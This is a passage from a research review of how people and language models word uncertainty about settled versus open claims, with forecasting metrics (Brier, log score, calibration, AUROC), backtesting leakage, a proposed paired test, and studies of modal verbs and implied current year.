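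The two groups gave similar numbers overall, but the "sure" answers depended more on the memory and the "chance" answers more on the habit. Tom either wore the cap or didn't, so the difference can't be due to whether the matter was settled. The word "sure" led people to consider what they remembered about one occasion, while "chance" led them to consider how often such things happen. A model that writes "there's a 60% chance that Spain won" about the July 2026 final may therefore be using base rates as people ordinarily do, and the wording alone isn't evidence that it has mistaken a finished match for a future one.

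### "I am uncertain" and "It is uncertain"

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in 1982 that people's choice of grammatical subject reflects where they locate uncertainty, with "my probability is" used for uncertainty in their own minds (*internal*) and "the probability is" for uncertainty in the world (*external*).

Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, found that people give higher numbers when they complete "I am __% certain" than "It is __% certain". In one football task, the average answers were 57% for "I am" and 45% for "It is". Listeners seem to expect this difference. Participants thought a doctor should recommend a new treatment if its success was about 60% certain in the "it" wording, but wanted about 69% in the "I" wording.

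In the football task, the numbers changed along with the pronoun. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, kept everything else the same. In their first experiment, 212 people described the safety of drugs made in the 1990s, today or in the future, and the date had no reliable effect on the pronoun they chose. In the second, 131 students at a Norwegian university chose between "I am" and "It is" for ten outcomes, each with a phrase such as "uncertain" or "quite certain". The table shows their choices and each claim's status in 2011, when they answered.

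| Outcome | Status | Chose "I am" |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden won their last match against Denmark | Settled | 96% |
| Lithuania is south of Latvia | Settled | 95% |
| What I will do tomorrow | Open | 95% |
| The UN was founded after the war | Settled | 92% |
| Toulouse is in France | Settled | 69% |
| Hans will accept the offer | Open | 66% |
| Spain will play in the 2012 European Championship | Open | 57% |
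| There is life on other planets | Settled | 49% |
| Sweden will win their next match against Denmark | Open | 38% |
| Robin Hood really lived | Settled | 26% |

The two Swedish matches come close to a direct test of settledness. The teams and the word "uncertain" are the same, but the share of "I am" answers falls from 96% for the past match to 38% for the future one. However, every student read about the past match immediately before the future one, and Juanchich and colleagues suspect that the contrast influenced the second answer.

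In the other rows, the wording does not depend on whether the claim is settled. Whether Robin Hood lived is a settled matter, yet most students preferred "It is not certain". Nearly all chose "I am uncertain" for their own plans for the next day, which were still open. Across the table, "I am" averages 71% for settled claims and 64% for open ones. The researchers' own grouping separates the answers much better, with "I am" at 88% for facts that anyone could look up, 64% for outcomes that knowledge helps to predict and 37% for matters that nobody can find out. People seem to say "I am uncertain" when they could know more, whether or not the outcome is already fixed.

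### Whether internal means epistemic

Løhre and Teigen treat internal and epistemic uncertainty as the same thing, since doubt in someone's mind is a lack of knowledge. Ülkümen and colleagues think uncertainty can be one without the other. For example, someone who has just named Turkey's capital in a quiz might put their chance of being right at 90%. The uncertainty is about their own mind, but they may have based the figure on how often they are right when they feel this confident, which is aleatory reasoning. Conversely, "I am 80% sure that Aaron will finish on time" is about the outside world but may express confidence in one particular picture of how Aaron's work will go.

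In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) had 192 people rate eight sentences that all gave rain an 80% probability. The sentences combined "I" or an impersonal subject with either confidence words or likelihood words. Replacing "I" with the impersonal subject made a sentence seem about one point more objective on a four-point scale. It did not reliably change whether the speaker seemed to be reading today's signs or counting similar days in the past. Replacing "certain" or "sure" with "probability" or "chance" moved the ratings towards counting similar days but did not change how objective the sentence seemed. On this account, the pronoun marks how subjective a judgement is, and the uncertainty word marks whether it is epistemic or aleatory.

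That second effect was only 0.13 of a point. Teigen and Løhre also objected that some of the "I" sentences could not be compared with the rest, because "I think there is an 80% probability" has two subjects and two expressions of uncertainty. Juanchich and colleagues add that their Norwegian results do not fit the idea that "I" marks subjectivity. Life on other planets is far more a matter of opinion than the founding of the UN, yet it drew many more "It is" answers. They take no position on whether internal and epistemic uncertainty are the same, although their comparison of the theories lists the two as synonyms.

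The example about Turkey's capital is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, even if the experiment is weak evidence that people word them differently in everyday speech. The same issue arises when a language model states its confidence. "I am 90% sure" sounds like a remark about one piece of knowledge, but a calibration test treats it as a claim about how often such answers are right.

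### When "certain" makes a claim weaker

A confident speaker can also leave out any mention of confidence. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 participants, and found that people often trust a statement more when it doesn't mention certainty. If a woman woken in the night says "It is three o'clock", 70% of participants think she has checked the time. The figure falls to 38% if she says "It is certainly three o'clock" and to 28% if she says "I am certain it is three o'clock".

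Predictions are a partial exception. In one study, participants compared a political scientist who said that a candidate "will win" with another who said "it is certain" that a different candidate would win. 70% thought the second was more likely to be right. When a new group saw "I am certain" instead, only 42% did. However, the advantage of "it is certain" over "will" almost vanished when the researchers repeated the question.

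The evidence for a difference between "It is certain" and "I am certain" is stronger. In the final study, 481 people read a climate scientist's forecast of warming in Australia. On average, they gave it a 73.5% probability when it was worded with "It is certain", 69.3% with a plain "will" and 65.2% with "I am certain". Only the difference between the two "certain" wordings was statistically reliable.

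The outcome of a future election is normally open, so "it is certain that she will win" is the least accurate of these wordings, yet readers trusted it at least as much as the others. Their trust is therefore a poor guide to whether a wording suits an open event. Similarly, Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people accept "It is uncertain" from a decision-maker more readily than "I am uncertain". People do accept "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information, perhaps because it suggests that the information exists.

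### "Will", "may" and the present tense

English speakers usually need "will" or another marker to predict rain, but Dutch speakers can use the plain present tense, as in *Morgen regent het* (literally "Tomorrow rains it"). A present-tense sentence about the future is therefore weaker evidence that an event is scheduled in Dutch than in English.

*Not When But Whether* (Robertson and Roberts, 2023) addresses an earlier hypothesis that speakers value future rewards less if their language makes them mark the future with a tense. *Low-certainty modals not future tenses cause increased psychological discounting in English*, by Robertson, Roberts and colleagues, argues that weak modals such as "may" explain the lower value better than tense does. English speakers in the study used more of these modals than Dutch speakers did, and this greater use was associated with a lower value on delayed rewards,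 while the future tense had no effect. *Increased low-certainty modal verb use in English relative to Dutch*, an undergraduate thesis by Lu (2024), examines whether such modals also make future events seem less probable.

If this is right, English grammar pushes speakers to say how sure they are where Dutch lets them leave that out. A model's use of "may" could then differ between languages for reasons unrelated to its estimates. But comparing two languages can't show whether English speakers keep "will" for settled events and "may" for open ones.

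### Other influences on the choice of words

People also choose these words for reasons that have little to do with either kind of uncertainty. Juanchich and colleagues asked participants to describe the roll of a die, which is pure chance whatever the odds. For an outcome with a five-in-six probability, 61% chose "I am", but for an even chance 40% did. Participants also tended to copy the grammar of someone they were contradicting. In reply to "I am", 64% used "I am", and in reply to "It is", 70% used "It is". A chatbot that did the same would change its wording to match the user's, even if the event stayed the same.

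Self-interest may also affect the wording. Ülkümen and colleagues describe an unpublished analysis of earnings calls from more than 1,000 companies on American stock exchanges. Companies used words such as "chance" and "probability" more often when earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts, and used words such as "sure" more often when earnings beat them. A model trained on transcripts like these could learn to associate "chance" with bad news.

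People are inconsistent even when they choose directly between settled and unsettled outcomes. Juanchich and colleagues note that in hypothetical scenarios people would rather bet on a die that has not been thrown than on one already thrown and hidden, but with real dice they prefer to guess after the throw. A fair test of wording would have to keep the odds, the question's phrasing and the stakes the same, and change only whether the outcome is fixed, for example by asking about a coin before a toss and after it has landed out of sight.

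## How to measure whether a model separates the two

Most tests of language models on future events use a few standard formulas to score the model's probabilities against the outcomes. Nobody designed these formulas to separate settled claims from open ones, and a model that can't tell the two apart may still get a perfect score on one of the formulas.

### Formulas for scoring probabilities

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to *N* claims. Let *p* be the probability it gives a claim, and let *y* be 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the two:

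Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower score is better, and probabilities far from the outcomes raise it, whatever the reason. The score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If a forecaster believes *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The expected score is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a claim known to be true and 0.25 for a fair coin flip, so even a perfect forecaster has an expected score above 0 on open claims.

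By this formula, giving a certain eclipse a 90% chance costs 0.01, the same as giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend reporting the *logarithmic score* as well, which is also proper:

Log score = *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

The logarithmic score detects misplaced certainty, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. It also penalizes needless doubt about settled claims more heavily. The penalty for the hedge on the eclipse is about five times as large as the penalty for the error about the coin.

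*Expected calibration error* (ECE) detects probabilities that are too high or too low for the claims that receive them. Researchers sort the claims into bins of similar probability and compare each bin's average stated probability, conf(*b*), with the share of its claims that came true, acc(*b*):

ECE = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of claims in the bin.

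AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", detects whether the probabilities put claims in the right order. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Applied to claims, the bet is that a random claim that came true got a higher probability than a random claim that did not:

AUROC = P(*p*<sub>true</sub> > *p*<sub>false</sub>) + ½ P(*p*<sub>true</sub> = *p*<sub>false</sub>)

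A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on how the model ranks the claims, so a model that gives 52% to every claim that comes true and 51% to every other claim scores 1.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, researchers group the claims by stated probability. In group *k*, a model gives probability *p<sub>k</sub>* to *n<sub>k</sub>* claims, and a share *o<sub>k</sub>* of them come true. Across all claims, the share that come true is *o*.

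| Part | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | (1/*N*) Σ *n<sub>k</sub>* (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *o<sub>k</sub>*)² | Miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name |
| Resolution | (1/*N*) Σ *n<sub>k</sub>* (*o<sub>k</sub>* − *o*)² | Whether the forecaster's groups have different outcome rates |
| Uncertainty | *o*(1 − *o*) | How mixed the outcomes are, which is the same for every forecaster |

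A forecaster who gives every claim the same probability puts them all in one group and so has zero resolution, as Siegert (2013) notes in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*.

### Perfect calibration without any separation

Suppose a test contains ten settled claims, all of which come true, and ten open claims, five of which come true. Model A gives every claim a probability of 95%, and Model B gives every claim 75%. Model C gives the settled claims 99% and the open ones 50%. Model D gives the settled claims 50% and the open ones 99%.

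| Model | Settled | Open | ECE | Brier | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.370 | 0.0625 | 0.17 |

B is perfectly calibrated, since 15 of the 20 claims came true, but it gives an eclipse and a coin toss the same probability. Its ECE is even lower than C's. Calibration alone therefore can't show whether a model separates settled claims from contingent ones, but resolution shows that A and B both fail to.

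Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won, not 10%. It also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. Calibration and resolution can also move in opposite directions in real models. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found that forecasts from Claude Opus (Claude 4 generation) were better calibrated but had lower resolution for events after the training cutoff than for earlier ones.

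Model D shows why resolution isn't enough on its own. D has the same resolution as C because the formula compares outcome rates between groups without accounting for which group got the higher probability. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that even a forecaster who is wrong every time gets the maximum resolution. AUROC and the Brier score both reveal D's failure.

Small tests also tend to overestimate resolution, because outcome rates differ by chance between groups of only a few claims. Siegert simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts with a true resolution of 0.029, and the usual estimate was about 10% too high on average. A model whose probabilities varied at random could therefore seem to separate claims slightly.

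### The covered coin

Resolution shows whether a model separates claims by how often they come true, but a settled claim and an open one can have the same probability. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a hand, and is about to toss another. A model should give heads a probability of 0.5 for both tosses. The scoring formulas use only probabilities and outcomes, so a model that distinguishes the settled toss from the open one can get the same score as a model that doesn't.

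The two models can still differ in their wording. "It has landed, but I don't know which way" fits only the covered coin, and "It could go either way" fits the coming toss better. "There's a 50% chance of heads" fits both, because people also talk about chance when the outcome is already settled.

Even a determinist has a reason to word the two differently, because anyone can check the first result by lifting the hand, but nobody can look up the second.

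### Scoring the wording

The easiest method is to count hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a version of it to study moral verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They counted confidence words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracted uncertainty words such as "perhaps" and "seems", and reported the difference per 100 words. But word lists make predictable mistakes. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025) note in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* that many cue words have several meanings, and that writers often express uncertainty without a cue word, for example by describing a study's limitations. Their system adds grammatical patterns and checks whose uncertainty a sentence reports. It was right about 81% of the time, better than the language models they compared it with.

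Counting hedges cannot solve the coin problem, though, because "It might have landed heads" and "It might land heads" contain the same hedge, and "Nobody has looked yet" contains none.

Other researchers convert phrases into numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) had 94 people read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and estimate the probability Sonia had in mind. They tested 14 expressions and kept the full spread of answers for each. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 sentences written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models. They removed ratings too far from the average for each confidence level, which left 12,762 ratings and only 1,622 sentences with the required three. Some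 of the discarded ratings may have been honest disagreement, in which case the filter makes the scale look more precise than it is. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) deals with disagreement by fitting a probability distribution to each expression instead of a single number. Its template sentences include both "It rains tomorrow", which is open, and "The neighbour is home", which is settled but unknown. Combining ratings across such sentences hides any difference between the two kinds of claim. Converting expressions to probabilities also removes the difference the test is meant to measure, because "I don't know which way it landed" and "It could go either way" would both become about 50%.

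Language models can also judge how confident a phrase sounds. In Belem and colleagues' study, seven of ten models from 2024 or earlier matched the most common human readings better than the average person did. But the models' own beliefs influenced their readings. When the sentences were about general knowledge, the six best models rated the same phrases an average of 7 points lower if the claim was false. For "possible", the gap was nearly 50 points. A judge with this bias could read "possible" as more confident about the 2027 eclipse than about Spain winning in 2030, and so report a difference that the tested model never expressed.

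One remedy is to hide the event from the judge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model extract only the hedges from an answer, without any of its factual content. But the prompt also excludes phrases that mention a date or missing information. It reduces "That information isn't available to me, so I can't respond with certainty" to "I can't respond with certainty", dropping the clause that suggests an answer already exists.

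Tao and colleagues instead trained a small model on human ratings to do the conversion. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. The small model had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same survey.

Human raters can read a whole answer and notice its tense, but they are slow and often disagree. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort free-text answers into five kinds of verdict, the raters agreed on 66% of them, and on 89% with the categories reduced to two. But human raters may be fairer to hedged answers than model judges are. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that hedges biased model judges against an answer but did not bias people, although the human check covered only 100 examples. For settled and open claims, it is probably best to ask human raters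 a simple question, such as whether the answer treats the result as already fixed.

### Traps

Waiting for events to happen takes time, so researchers often *backtest* by asking a model about past events as if they were still to come. If the result was in the model's training data, a flat "will" that comes from memory would look like overconfidence or skill. Training data may include events after a model's stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. They caution that it may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting.

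A question can also give away its answer. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. But a model that knows it is being graded in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner.

Even partial knowledge of a result can make a model's forecasts score considerably better. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) suppose that this knowledge moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The error is then multiplied by (1 − *w*) and the Brier score falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*), so moving halfway cuts the score by 75%. The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this is weak evidence of leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers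 came after their cutoffs, and four still did noticeably better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful over time. To measure leakage, researchers need further evidence, such as a sudden jump in errors exactly at a known cutoff or a comparison with a similar model that could not have seen the answers.

A model may also write about a finished event as if it were still to come. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and looked for the year at which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones. Across 13 base models from older families such as Pythia and Llama 3, that year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. A system prompt that named a different current year changed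 the year models stated for 94.6% of target years, but changed the year implied by their verbs for only 1.7%. Telling a model that it is December 2026 may therefore not stop it from writing that the 2026 World Cup final "will" take place. A test should count this mistake about the date separately from a failure to distinguish settled claims from contingent ones.

The mix of questions also matters. Every settled claim in the example above was true, so a model could do well on that half by always agreeing. A fair test also needs false settled claims, such as an eclipse predicted for the wrong day. Forecasting benchmarks contain few settled claims of any kind. Li, Li and Cong, for example, took their questions from the betting site Polymarket and note that its use of real money filters out trivially known answers. Resolution on such a set mainly measures how well a model separates likely open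 events from unlikely ones.

Leaderboards can also reward models for treating an open event as settled. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions that mostly depend on who wins an American presidential election. If every answer depends on it completely and the race is even, an honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who assumes one winner scores either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but beats every honest forecaster half the time. Testing over several separate periods makes it less likely that a forecaster stays ahead through lucky guesses.

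### A direct test

A direct test would use pairs of questions that differ only in whether the result is settled. The questions must not state this outright, or a model could simply repeat a phrase like "has already landed". One option is to make the model infer it from the times. For example, a programme lists the toss of a fair coin, which a referee will uncover at 2:10. It is now 2:05, and everything is running on time. If the toss is listed for 2:00, the result is settled, but if it is listed for 2:08, the result is open. In both versions, the claim that the referee will uncover heads is about the future.

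| Claim to discuss | Time now | Settled version | Open version | Correct probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin will show heads at 2:10 | 2:05 | Toss at 2:00 | Toss at 2:08 | 50% |
| Friday's announcement will name ticket 7 of 10 | Thursday | Draw on Wednesday | Draw on Friday morning | 10% |
| Friday's envelope will name the first of two evenly matched candidates | Thursday | Secret vote on Wednesday | Secret vote on Friday morning | 50% |

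Because the events are invented, the answers can't be in the training data. The correct probability *p* of each event is also known in advance, so researchers can immediately score the stated probability *q* as (*q* − *p*)², the avoidable part of the Brier score. They should ask for the probability and the free-text answer in separate conversations, in case giving a number changes the wording. Each version also needs its own conversation, since people who see both may exaggerate the contrast.

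To score the wording, human raters could read the two free-text answers without the questions and guess which belongs to the event that has already happened. Researchers would first remove times and dates from the answers. If a model words both versions alike, the raters will be right about half the time, however good its probabilities are. To distinguish a true success rate of 60% from guessing, the test would need about 200 pairs. Some pairs should be paraphrases of the same version, as a control. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models from around 2025 gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of dilemmas even when nothing had changed, so some differences between answers are noise.

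A follow-up question can test whether a model acts on the distinction. Suppose a reliable witness saw the coin at 2:04 with heads facing up. If the toss was at 2:00, the model should now be almost certain of heads. If the toss is at 2:08, the witness saw the coin before it was tossed, so the model's probability for heads should stay close to 50%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used follow-up evidence in a similar way to study beliefs about coins with an unknown bias. An observer who initially considers every bias equally likely gives heads a 50% chance after one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to about 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, and found that the form of the evidence affected how far the models' estimates moved. The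 same 64 tosses had the influence of 20 to 53 new ones when written out in full, and of 9 to 151 when summarised as counts. The witness's report should therefore have the same wording in both versions.

These puzzles would show whether a model can tell settled claims from contingent ones, but not whether it does so when people ask about elections or travel. A second set of questions should therefore pair real claims on the same subject, such as one about the date of a final and one about who will win it. These pairs can't be matched as closely, because the correct probabilities differ, but they are more like the questions people ordinarily ask.

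No published study appears to have run a test of this kind on future-tense claims. The nearest is a small experiment in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). The researchers trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions whose answers were a single 0 or 1. A digit in each question showed which of two groups it belonged to. In the first group, each answer was picked at random once and then kept. The second group represented aleatory uncertainty. When the prompt supplied an answer to the same question, the model used it for the first group and ignored it for the second. A small model can thus learn to treat two kinds of uncertainty differently when a label identifies them, without having to work out for itself which questions are settled. The experiment did not test ordinary English or the wording of answers.

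*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) observes that researchers testing models on ordinary language have generally studied hedging, stated confidence and refusals to answer separately, often with only a few models.

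## Controlled tests of modal verbs and tense

Nobody has run the paired coin test, but several experiments share its main advantage, which is that the researchers wrote the materials and so knew the right answers beforehand. Each covers part of the problem. Some test whether a model picks a word that fits the strength of the evidence. Others test whether its verbs agree with the date, or whether it rates an impossible event as less likely than a merely strange one. Most of the tested models came out in 2024 or earlier.

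### "May" or "has to"

Suppose a toy is in one of three boxes, coloured red, green and blue. If it is not in the red or green box, it has to be in the blue box. If we know only that it is not in the red box, it may be in the blue box, but saying it "has to be" there goes beyond the evidence.

Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, built 150 short stories on this pattern to test whether models know what such words mean. They argue that researchers studying verbalised confidence usually assume models have this knowledge and focus only on getting them to use the words at the right time.

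The stories are about hidden objects, a crime, a trip between cities, a grocery promotion or fictional characters. Each story has one version in which the evidence forces a conclusion and another in which it leaves the matter open. Fifty stories are plain, fifty begin with a solved example that uses both words correctly, and the other fifty are counterfactual. In one counterfactual story, the toy is in the red box because Tom moved it there yesterday, and the model has to work out where it would be if he hadn't.

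The models answered each question in three formats. In the first, they filled the gap in "The toy _ be in the blue box" with "may" or "has to". In the other two, they gave the number of the right word or the number of the better of two complete sentences. The models came from four open-weight families from 2024, each tested in a small version with 7–8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and a larger one with 70–72 billion.

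| Model | Correct answers | Both versions correct | Same word for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 2.4% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 11.8% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 11.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 45.1% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6% | 59.1% | 41% |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 82.2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 90.7% | 9% |

A model that always chose "has to" would score 50% but never get both versions of a story right. Because there are only two options, a model that gets exactly one version right must have chosen the same option for both. The last column gives the share of pairs in which this happened, which is twice the difference between the other two columns. In these pairs, the model's choice did not change with the evidence. This was the case in almost all pairs for Qwen2 7B and about one pair in eleven for Qwen2.5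 72B.

All four model families did better when the evidence forced a conclusion than when it left the matter open. An error on an open story means the model chose "has to" when the toy could still have been in another box, so only "may" was warranted. Choosing "may" when the evidence supports "has to" is a milder error, because the sentence is still true, only weaker than it could be.

The models therefore tended to overstate certainty, but to different degrees. The paper's regression implies almost no such tendency in Llama 3 8B, which must have repeated "may" about as often as "has to". The tendency was strongest in Llama 3 70B, and the figures suggest that it chose "has to" in over a third of the open stories. A preference for the last option, rather than a tendency to overstate certainty, could explain this error, because "may" always comes before "has to" in the paper's printed examples.

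A solved example at the start of the story did not noticeably help any of the model families, and it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy. All four families did best when they chose between complete sentences, which suggests that some of the errors came from the format rather than from misunderstanding the words. Li and colleagues did not test people on these stories, but they cite an earlier study in which adults scored 97–100% on a similar hidden-object task. The best model from 2024 was already close to that, so current frontier models can probably solve such puzzles easily.

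Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model separates settled claims about the future from contingent ones. The toy is already in one of the boxes, so its location is settled but unknown in both versions, and "may" expresses only epistemic uncertainty. A model could use "may" correctly here and still fail to distinguish this case from one in which Tom has yet to put the toy away. A version about the future would need to contrast "may" with "will", because "has to" is as awkward in forecasts as "must".

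### Knowing and believing what someone will do

The second experiment in the paper does include sentences about the future. It uses stories like those psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In one, Hannah and Amelia are in a hall with some corn in a drawer. Hannah leaves, Amelia moves the corn to a bathtub, and Hannah comes back. The model then has to complete sentences with "know", "believe" or "doubt", as if it had watched the events.

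| Sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| "I _ the corn is in the bathtub" | know |
| "I _ the corn is in the box" | doubt |
| "I _ Hannah will look for the corn in the drawer" | believe |
| "I _ Hannah will look for the corn in the bathtub" | doubt |

According to this answer key, a witness can know where the corn is but can only believe that Hannah will look in a particular place. This distinction is close to the one between settled and open claims.

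The models did much worse on this test. The small models got 36–57% of the answers right and the larger ones 61–73%, while random guessing would give 33%. Each story came with eight statements, and no model got all eight right more than 5.6% of the time. In every family, accuracy was much higher for facts about the corn than for claims about where someone will look.

This could mean that models say they "know" what people will do, but the paper reports only whether answers were right, not which wrong verb the models chose. The sentences about Hannah also require tracking a false belief, which is difficult in any tense. The answer key is also debatable, because people who know Hannah's habits might reasonably say "I know she'll look in the drawer". The result shows that these models were unreliable with such sentences, but not that they overstated the certainty of future events.

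### Which tense goes with which year

To describe an event as past or future, a model has to place it before or after the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues test where a model locates the present by having it continue the phrase "In [year] there". They define the model's implied present as the first year for which the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will" exceeds that of "was" and "were".

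The researchers counted "is" together with "will" because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". The test therefore detects only the boundary between the past and everything after it. "In 2027 there will be a total solar eclipse" and "In 2030 there will be a Spanish victory" would get the same result, although only the eclipse is settled.

The boundary seems to come from the training text. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2, an open model family, first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, selected one. Between these stages, the implied present moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter version. When the researchers counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text, the boundary moved from 2020 to 2024.

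The researchers also looked for the part of the model that links a year to a tense. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In OLMo 2 7B, they searched these numbers for a single direction, or one-dimensional *subspace*, that controls the verb's tense. They ran the model on an opening with one year, replaced the value along that direction with the value from an opening with a different year, and checked whether the tense changed to match. They found a direction for which this worked in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year, while randomly chosen directions did not work. The direction therefore influences the verb and does not merely correlate with it.

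In the early layers, however, the swap also worked more than 90% of the time with four-digit numbers that were not dates. There, the model may be reacting to a number that looks like a year, without yet representing it as a time.

### When the prompt gives a different year

A model's answer when asked for the current year comes from a later stage of training. Before OLMo 2 was trained on example conversations, it gave scattered answers to ten requests for the current year. Afterwards, it always answered 2023. The researchers found no consistent mechanism behind these answers, and the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the request.

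This may explain why a prompt can change the stated year without changing the tense. The success rates mentioned earlier, 94.6% for the stated year and 1.7% for the tense, come from a version of OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned with a system prompt giving the current year. The test covered 351 years, from 1900 to 2250, so the tense matched in only six. The present year implied by the tense stayed between 2019 and 2030.

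Most of those years are far from any date a real user would need, so the 1.7% probably overstates the practical problem. The paper gives detailed results for eight of them. With 2029 in the prompt, the tense switched at 2029, but with 2041 it switched at 2024. Only exact matches counted, so a model that missed by one year failed. Newer and larger models gave mixed results.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense matched the prompt |
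|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Direct edits to the weights of OLMo 2 1B moved the year at which it switches tense to within six years of each of the eight target years, but the model still gave its old answer when asked for the date.

### Events without a year

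People usually mention events by name, not by year, so van Adrichem and colleagues also tried 29 openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", about events between 2010 and 2028. Past tense dominated throughout, even for events that had not happened yet, and it was even more dominant in the versions trained on conversations. If the models had recalled each date and applied it, present and future verbs should have become more likely for events after 2023, when the training data end.

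Some of these openings are weak tests. "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there" was meant to refer to 2028, but the city also hosted the Games in 1932 and 1984, so "was" is a valid continuation. The models' training data could not have included another of the events, the 2025 DeepSeek release. The 2026 World Cup is a fairer example because the opening names all three host countries, which FIFA had chosen long before 2023. But "During the World Cup, there" still sounds like the start of a report written afterwards, so the models may have followed the usual style of such sentences regardless of the date.

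These results come from next-word probabilities, but chat models can also answer questions. In *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four chat models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B) a passage with a dated timeline, replaced the names with letters, and set the "current time" to various years. The models then rated how close each event was to that time, from 0 to 1.

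All four models gave their highest ratings to events at the stated present. Within about 50 years of that date, ratings fell in both directions, more steeply for future events than for past ones. Beyond that range, the ratings from Llama and GPT-4.1 mini became erratic. All four models clearly used the date in the prompt, although the task may require little more than subtracting one year from another. The task also doesn't show whether the models would have chosen the right verb.

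### Impossible or merely improbable

An event that would break the laws of nature cannot happen in any possible future, so the claim that it will happen is settled and false. A claim about an improbable but possible event may still be open. Two studies from 2025 tested whether models assign lower probabilities to sentences about impossible events than to sentences about improbable ones, and they reached different conclusions.

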